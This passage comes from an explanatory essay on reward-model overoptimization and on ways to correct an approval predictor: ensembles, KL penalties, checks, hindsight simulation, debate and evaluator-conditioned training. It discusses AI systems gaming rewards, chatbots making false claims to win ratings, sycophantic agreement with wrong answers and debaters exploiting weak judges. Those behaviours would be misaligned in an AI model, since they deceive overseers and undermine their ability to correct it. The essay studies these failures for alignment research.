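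If a single reward model makes mistakes, developers can train several and average their scores. They can also subtract the standard deviation from the average, so that actions on which the models disagree score lower.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that this worked very well in a setup like Gao and colleagues'. With 25% label noise, performance stayed close to its best even in very long training runs, so stopping early was unnecessary. The method still helped with 35% noise.

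In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five copies of a model with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time.

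This disagreement made ensembles useful. For Reddit posts, summaries chosen using a single large reward model beat the original language model's summaries 85.3% of the time, as scored by an even larger reward model. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90% with one whose members differed in pretraining. The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. Evaluation with a separate language model showed more overoptimization than the larger reward model did.

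The ensembles did not prevent errors that all their members shared. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

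Combining different evaluators has a similar limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged solutions to grade-school math problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single model's, but in long training runs it still rose while accuracy fell.

Ensembles have a more basic limit when Hugh cannot judge the actions. Disagreement among the models shows where the ratings leave the score uncertain, but not where Hugh was wrong. If all the models have learned Hugh's taste for technical vocabulary, they will agree on the score for the nanotechnology plan.

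Developers who identify a shared error, such as a preference for length, can penalize it directly. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026) found that a length penalty made answers shorter as intended while making the language model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Selection had shifted from length to other features that the reward model overvalued. The paper also proves that scores on a fixed set of test answers can be identical whether a correction has worked, moved the problem or gone too far. This holds even if developers know the true reward of every test answer, because the distribution of the trained model's answers will differ from that of the test answers.

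### Staying close to the original model

The KL penalty keeps a language model close to its original behavior, where the reward model is more likely to be accurate. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

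*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose, for example, that a proportion 1/x² of the original model's answers have an error larger than x, so that one in a million has an error above 1,000. If the new model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If it instead gives answers with an error above one million, once in 100,000 times, it achieves the same increase with a divergence of about 0.00015.

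The new model therefore gets an excellent score, although its answers are almost always the same as before and their true quality hardly changes. This strategy fails when errors are normally distributed, because errors above 1,000 standard deviations are so improbable that giving answers with such errors 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can make true quality arbitrarily high if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit. They examined two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed, and searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

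Hugh's ratings are between 0 and 1, and a bounded score can't be heavy-tailed, so this particular failure can't occur. A bad plan could still get a rating of 1. The theorem that guarantees good results also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably aren't. For example, independence would fail if plans became more polished by losing substance.

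### Lower scores for unfamiliar actions

A more direct remedy is to lower the scores of actions unlike those in the training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares such a method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with using the lowest score in an ensemble. The proxy score rose throughout training under all three. In human evaluations, performance under ordinary training had improved after 79 steps but declined severely by step 158. It remained stable with the lowest-score method and kept improving with the new one. Adding 15% label noise worsened every method's results, but the new method still performed best.

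In the best-of-100 example, the ideal correction is to multiply each score by its shrinkage factor. The best judgeable action then gets 2.24 and the best unjudgeable one 1.12, so Arthur chooses correctly. To make this correction, the developers need to know how large the errors are for each kind of action, and they can't learn that from Hugh's ratings of actions he doesn't understand.

Unfamiliarity is an imperfect substitute for that knowledge. If Hugh has rated a thousand nanotechnology plans without understanding any of them, another one will look familiar and keep its high score. If he has rated none, the plan will get a low score even if it is brilliant. The second outcome is much safer, but it has the same drawback as refusing every inscrutable proposal for a particle accelerator. Conservative scoring can keep the agent within the range of actions people have rated, but it can't identify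 the good actions outside that range.

### Errors that do no harm

Some errors matter much less than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study *policy gradient* methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest version of their mathematical model, the pressure to make an answer more common is

current probability × (score − current average score)

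An error is usually harmless if the incorrect score is below average, because the answer still won't become more common. The exception is when the answer was actually the best one. An error on an answer the model almost never gives is also harmless, because training barely reinforces an answer that rare.

An error in the reward can even help. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and 20%, and all the others have −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the pressure is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best answer and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. Training on correct rewards initially favors the mediocre answer and may keep favoring it for a very long time. Wrongly giving the mediocre answer −1 lets training move straight to the best one. For the same reason, wrongly giving a bad answer a mediocre score can delay progress even if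 another answer still scores higher.

The proofs assume a simplified language model, exact gradients and a single question, but the experiments used four real language models, trained with 13 reward models each. Adjusting the standard accuracy measure to ignore errors likely to be harmless usually made it better at predicting which reward model would produce the best results, as judged by another reward model. Still, the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A reward model's accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a language model trains against it.

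These results give some support to conservative scoring, since underrating a nanotechnology plan does little harm unless the plan is excellent. They are less reassuring about overrated plans that the agent would rarely think of. Policy gradient methods hardly respond to such plans, but Arthur compares every action on his list, so he will find an overrated plan there even if it was initially very improbable.

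### Does the agent fail gracefully?

Christiano expected approval-directed agents to "fail gracefully", so that a careless Hugh would produce a merely lackadaisical Arthur.

This is convincing if Hugh's carelessness is random. His random clicks then average out, and Arthur has little to select for. Even the large independent errors in the best-of-100 example are fairly benign in this sense, because the winning action is worth 1.12 when a random one is worth 0. In the heavy-tailed case, quality falls back to about the original model's average but not below it. (If the average nanotechnology plan is dangerous, this is small comfort.)

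People who rate superficially tend to judge by appearance, so their errors are predictable. Arthur then selects for appearance as effectively as he would have selected for quality. If appearance comes at the expense of quality, he can choose an action worse than a random one. Gao and colleagues' fitted curves also have no lower bound, and with enough selection they fall below their starting point.

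People may also be slower to notice the problem than Christiano expected. His exception was a Hugh who deliberately approves of concealment. But Hugh can also approve of it unintentionally, like the rater in Lang and colleagues' example who preferred installation logs with no error messages.

Part of the claim still holds, because even a barely attentive Hugh would disapprove of an obvious attempt to take control away from him. The claim is also more plausible for an agent that chooses among a few ordinary options than for one that searches widely. In the example, Arthur loses quality when he takes the best-scoring unjudgeable action instead of the best-scoring judgeable one. The loss is 0.69 when he has 10 actions of each kind, 1.12 when he has 100 and 1.72 when he has 10,000.

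## Whether rare checks can correct the predictor

Once Arthur chooses actions by their predicted ratings, the natural way to catch the predictor's errors is a *check*, in which Hugh himself rates an action the predictor has already scored. At Christiano's example rate of one decision in 100,000, Hugh would do 50 checks in five million decisions. Their effect on the predictor depends on what Hugh knows when he does them.

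### Fifty checks

Suppose Hugh checks 50 plans that he can't judge unaided and answers yes or no to each. Forty of the plans are either both polished and sound or neither, so the naive and informed rules predict the same answer. The other ten are polished but unsound or sound but plain, so the rules predict opposite answers. Under both rules, Hugh slips at random 2% of the time, so an answer has probability 0.98 under a rule that predicts it and 0.02 under one that doesn't.

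The 40 plans don't change the odds between the rules. On each of the other ten plans, Hugh's answer multiplies the odds in favor of the rule that predicted it by 0.98 / 0.02 = 49.

| What Hugh does at the ten disagreements | Effect of each answer | Effect of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by polish | Naive rule 49 times more likely | Naive rule about 8 × 10^16 times more likely |
| Abstains | None | None |
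| Understands the plan, or has seen how it turned out | Informed rule 49 times more likely | Informed rule about 8 × 10^16 times more likely |

If Hugh rates an action by how polished it looks, the developers would have been better off without his rating. Abstaining does no harm, provided the software treats an abstention as a missing rating rather than a low one.

Hugh may also detect some faults and miss others. If he is right with probability q at each disagreement and otherwise goes by polish, n disagreements typically multiply the odds of the informed rule by

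49^(n × (2q − 1))

When q is 60%, ten disagreements make the informed rule about 2,400 times more likely, and a hundred make it 49^20 times more likely. When q is 40%, the same numbers apply to the naive rule. More checks move the odds further, but the direction depends only on whether Hugh is right more than half the time. (A rule on which polish fools Hugh 40% of the time would fit the first case better than either of the original two. It would still rank sound plans above polished ones, though only narrowly.)

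If Hugh can detect the faults, the number of checks matters. Ten informed answers would offset only half of the 20 mistakes in his earlier 1,000 ratings if the predictor gave every rating equal weight. Those ten answers provide about 56 bits of evidence, so overcoming the 9,000-bit head start in Christiano's invented numbers would take about 1,600 disagreements, or 8,000 checks if one in five produces a disagreement. Developers could reduce the number of checks by choosing plans where disagreement is likely, such as those where a truth probe on the network's activations contradicts the predicted rating.

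### Predicting the checker

Even informed checks, however many there are, cannot distinguish the informed rule from a *checker rule*, which predicts whatever the person doing the check will say, given what that person will be shown. If a physicist spends a week explaining each of the 50 plans to Hugh, both rules predict his informed answer every time.

They differ on plans for which the predictor forecasts no explanation. If no physicist understands metastable covalent plasma flux resonances, the checker rule predicts Hugh's naive approval, which is what he would say without an explanation. It does the same for plans whose results will take thirty years to appear, if Hugh normally rates plans after seeing their results.

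The size of this gap depends on how developers choose which actions to check. If they select actions at random and explain each one equally thoroughly, the checker rule predicts informed approval for any action that such an explanation could make clear. If they explain only the actions that are easy to explain, a capable predictor can learn to recognize those actions and predict naive approval for the rest. Random selection therefore helps, but not with actions that nobody can explain.

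To find out which rule a predictor has learned, developers need plans that they know to be sound or unsound but that look as if nobody will explain them. They could test the predictor on these plans without training on them. Training on them might only teach the predictor to model checkers as sometimes better informed, much as a reporter in the SmartVault example could go on imitating a better-informed human.

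### Consulting Hugh

Christiano suggests that Arthur can avoid deep misunderstandings by choosing to "consult Hugh", provided Hugh approves of being asked.

Suppose Hugh would rate being asked at 0.7. Arthur thinks Hugh is equally likely to rate one plan at 0.95 or 0.1. The plan's expected rating is 0.525, so Arthur asks. Arthur is almost certain that Hugh would be impressed by the nanotechnology plan's vocabulary and rate it at 0.9, so he goes ahead without asking. Arthur consults Hugh when he can't predict Hugh's rating, which may have little to do with whether Hugh understands the plan.

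Hugh may be unable to judge a plan in an unfamiliar field, but he can usually tell that the field is unfamiliar. If he consistently gives Arthur low ratings for acting in such fields without asking, the predictor can learn this from cases Hugh is able to judge, and Arthur will ask about the nanotechnology plan. Asking adds nothing if Hugh then reads the plan and rates it 0.9, as Arthur predicted, but it does help if Hugh finds an expert, orders a small trial or refuses to proceed.

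Consulting works much better when the misunderstanding is Arthur's. If Arthur doesn't know whether Hugh would accept a noisier house in exchange for a warmer one, Hugh can tell him.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured what consulting people can add on a factual task. They built an AI rater that searched the web and judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the rater's confidence. When confidence was 62% or lower, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority verdict of human raters.

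On all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the human majority 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Deferring to people on those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

So consulting people can help even when they are worse judges overall. It helped here because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and because people could research the sentences themselves and made different mistakes. Neither condition seems likely to hold for the nanotechnology plan. By these figures, the AI also made about 236 mistakes, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences sent to people. Nobody checked the other 125 or so because the AI was confident about them.

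### Rating after the outcome

Developers can let Hugh rate a plan after seeing the outcome, instead of asking him to predict how it will turn out. Real outcomes may be slow to arrive or dangerous to wait for, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them.

The main experiments involved a shopping chatbot. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot which of three products meets it. Only the chatbot can see the products' features. In ordinary training, the customer rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation. In *hindsight simulation*, the customer decides whether to buy, learns from a simulation whether the product meets the requirement, and only then rates the chatbot.

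This should help because an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can raise expectations by making false claims. The simulator doesn't need the conversation as input, so false claims don't affect the outcome it predicts. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulator is the AI's own model of the world and contains mistakes.

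A large language model played the customer during training. The researchers then had 200 people use the finished chatbots across ten shopping scenarios. True utility was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, utility was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
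|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings did not distinguish the two chatbots, although one left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The developers would have learned almost nothing from fifty checks of this kind. The ratings changed completely once people learned one fact about the product.

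This is good evidence that hindsight helps when an outcome is easy to look up and understand. The customers could judge a television once they knew its resolution. For the nanotechnology plan, someone would have to simulate physics that only the AI understands, then describe the result in terms Hugh can follow. A misleading description would cause the same problem as the SmartVault's camera.

A simulator that ignores the AI's claims can also be wrong about the plan itself. If it makes large errors, Arthur will tend to find the plans whose outcomes it overrates, as he did in the best-of-100 example. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage processes will need more adaptive simulations than theirs.

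### Raters with help

Another way to improve a check is to help Hugh understand the plan before he rates it. The best-known proposal is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Its proponents hope that each debater will point out any fault the other conceals.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this in five experiments with 507 people. The topics were ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. They chose between two specific statements, read a debate and chose again. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each and a limit of 100 words per turn. For comparison, other participants had a single AI adviser, which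 argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

| Procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

In the example of the 50 checks, Hugh's answers tend to favor the informed rule only if he is right more than half the time at the ten disagreements. If his accuracy there were 41.3%, his answers would typically make the naive rule about 870 times more likely. At 57.6%, they would make the informed rule about 370 times more likely, and at 65.3%, about 150,000 times. A fairly modest improvement in accuracy could therefore change which rule the checks favor.

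The figures for single judges fit a sample of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The improvement is statistically significant, but a sample of that size can't rule out that judges still do no better than a coin toss after a debate. The group result is more clearly above half. (Discussion within the groups added nothing beyond the debate itself.)

Consulting a single adviser, the closest match to Hugh reading a plan written by its advocate, didn't help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after sessions with one adviser.

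Raters were also more accurate when they were more confident. In Carro and colleagues' pooled debate data, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those where the judge's confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgments met that threshold. Asking unsure raters to abstain would make the remaining ratings more reliable, but a threshold that high would discard most ratings.

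Developers can't simply replace Hugh with a weaker AI judge. Without any instructions about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helped in a use closer to a check, where a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answer to provide a training reward. The paper also cites earlier work on four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

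Simpler help may work better than debate when raters can do their own research. Jain and colleagues showed people different parts of their AI rater's output for the sentences it was unsure about. Unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quotations from sources raised this to 73.3%, but a short debate did not help. The form of assistance mattered most when the AI was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the verdict was right, but significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when the verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

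After the raters had practiced, their unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations then no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate.

These results support Christiano's hope that AI assistants can help Hugh rate actions he couldn't judge alone. But the researchers knew the answers to the questions and could explain them to a layperson in a few hundred words. Debate on the nanotechnology plan would work if the plan's fault were something like a step that assumes more energy than the plan provides, but it would be much less useful if seeing the fault required expertise in a field that doesn't exist yet. Carro and colleagues also cite work in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

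### A few good ratings or many cheap ones

Explanations, debates and simulations make ratings more expensive. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studies how to divide a fixed budget between cheap, unreliable labels and expensive, correct ones.

As in EleutherAI's weak-to-strong experiments, a small model provided the cheap labels and Llama 3 learned from them. The student trained on the cheap labels first and then on the correct ones. The table assumes that a correct label costs 1 unit and a cheap one 0.1, and shows the best results for the basic method:

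| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy of the student |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With a small budget, buying only cheap labels worked best, because the budget could not cover enough correct labels to learn from. With a large budget, cheap labels were a waste of money. With a budget in between, a mixture worked best, since the student learned roughly what the task was from the cheap labels and refined that understanding with the correct ones.

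Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels for the examples the student was least certain about after its first round of training. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257 and made no difference at the two larger budgets. It has the same weakness as Arthur consulting Hugh when he is unsure, because it misses examples on which the student is confidently wrong.

More capable models needed fewer correct labels. Ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted, were enough for GPT-4o mini to reach 92% accuracy on a broad set of exam questions. Something other than the model's size, such as earlier training on similar tasks, may explain this. Still, the result suggests that 50 informed checks could do much to correct the predictor if it can already tell which plans are sound and only has to learn that Hugh wants sound plans.

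There are two obstacles to applying these results to unjudgeable actions. First, the cheap labels in these experiments were right more often than wrong, so they helped the student. If Hugh is right about only 41% of the plans on which polish and soundness disagree, adding more of his ratings will do harm on those plans, however cheap the ratings are. Second, the experiments assume that correct labels can be bought. An informed rating of a plan might be worth buying even at a thousand times the cost of a naive one, but if nobody can understand the plan, nobody can provide an informed rating.

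### Learning the pattern of human error

If no one can give an informed rating of the least familiar plans, the predictor might learn how ratings go wrong on somewhat more familiar ones. A participant in a forum discussion of learned patches for such errors proposed scoring every situation by familiarity. In highly familiar situations, people understand quickly and fully, and the learner treats their ratings as accurate. In moderately familiar situations, people sometimes discover after careful thought that their first ratings were wrong. In unfamiliar situations, the learner assumes that some ratings are wrong in ways that even careful thought wouldn't reveal, and it infers these errors by extending the pattern from the moderately familiar ones.

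Suppose Hugh rates plans out of 10, first on reading them and again after a week's study. His first ratings of polished plans are too high by 0.5 points when familiarity is 0.8, by 1 point when it is 0.6 and by 1.5 points when it is 0.4. If this linear trend continues, they will be 2.5 points too high when familiarity is zero. If he then gives a completely unfamiliar, polished plan 9 out of 10, the corrected rating is 6.5.

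Even if the developers are right to trust Hugh's second thoughts over his first, the correction can't add knowledge that his ratings never contained. If his ratings of unfamiliar plans depend entirely on polish, subtracting the credit for polish leaves every plan with the same score. The predictor would need its own information to tell a brilliant plan from a worthless one. The straight line is also a guess, since new kinds of error might appear only at very low familiarity.

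Another participant objected that the learner would need a good prior over correct judgments, because it must extend them to cases where nobody could give feedback even in principle. It isn't clear what "correct" would mean in those cases, since no one can have a person think in isolation for 500 years. The proposer replied that people know some features of likely failures, such as seductive presentation, and that a learner should be able to use this knowledge. The discussion includes no experiment showing how well errors at middling familiarity predict errors at low familiarity.

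Another suggestion in the discussion was that people may be able to produce examples of bad actions even if they can't evaluate every action they are given. A physicist could take a plan that works, introduce a subtle flaw, polish the prose, and add the result to the predictor's training data with a low rating. She knows the right rating because she made the flaw. This would give the predictor informed ratings of plans that are polished but unsound. However, the examples would cover only flaws that someone can invent, and the AI's own plans may contain others.

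### Asking for an ideal evaluator

Developers could also tell the predictor how reliable each rating is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding to every training example a description of the evaluator who judged it. In use, the model is instead given a description of an ideal evaluator, even if no such evaluator took part in training. For an approval predictor, this would mean labeling Hugh's ordinary ratings "made in two minutes, without understanding" and later asking for the rating of someone who understands the plan completely.

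Their first experiment used only biased evaluators. They trained a language model to write about politics from examples with progressive or conservative slants, each labeled with its slant. They then asked it for an unbiased perspective, which had not appeared in training. An AI judge found 64.8% of the pairs of answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training on the same examples without labels. With randomly shuffled labels the figure was 49.4%, so the extra text alone did not explain the improvement. The model had been even-handed in 82.0% of pairs before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

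The second experiment concerned agreement with a user's mistakes. The model saw a one-digit addition problem with a proposed answer, which was wrong about half the time, and had to say whether it was correct. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

| Proposed answer | Reward for calling it correct | Reward for calling it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The larger of 1 and s | 0 |
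| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the model received it as a percentage from 33% to 100%. At test time, the label was 0%. Each version of the training ran nine times with different random seeds.

Without labels, the model called a wrong answer correct in 47.9% of cases. With labels, this fell to 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These rates appear to be shares of all the problems, so the model without labels agreed with nearly every wrong answer. The 21.6% is an average over nine runs, three of which failed to overcome the original model's tendency to agree. If those three stayed close to the original model's rate of 47.4%, the other six must have averaged around 10%.

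The reward table shows why labels could help so much. The model gets more reward for rejecting a wrong answer when s is below 1, and for accepting it when s is above 1. Because s averages 1, the two responses get the same average reward without labels, so the reward doesn't favor changing its behavior. With labels, the model can learn to be honest with the less suggestible evaluators and agreeable with the others. At 0%, it only has to continue the behavior that was already rewarded between 33% and 67%.

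Hugh's ratings of the nanotechnology plan have no such range, because they all come from someone who doesn't understand it. The political experiment is closer to his situation, since none of its training evaluators was unbiased. But the model was already fairly even-handed before training and presumably knew what "unbiased" meant. It could also interpret the phrase "the rating of someone who understands this plan", but to predict that rating it would need to know whether the plan works.

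Harris and colleagues raise an objection that amounts to the checker rule. A model may use the label to infer which real evaluator it is facing, in which case a label describing an evaluator who could not exist would give it little information. They expect the model to act on such labels to some extent, but they are uncertain and say the problem deserves more attention.

The experiments therefore show only that a model can learn how feedback depends on a stated property of the evaluator and can sometimes apply this to a somewhat better evaluator than any it has seen. Even for one-digit sums, it does not do so reliably. A harder version of the arithmetic test would restrict training to values of s above 1, so that every evaluator rewarded agreement with wrong answers, and then ask the model to answer for an evaluator at 0%. Because the model can add, a failure would show that it was still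 answering for the evaluators from training.
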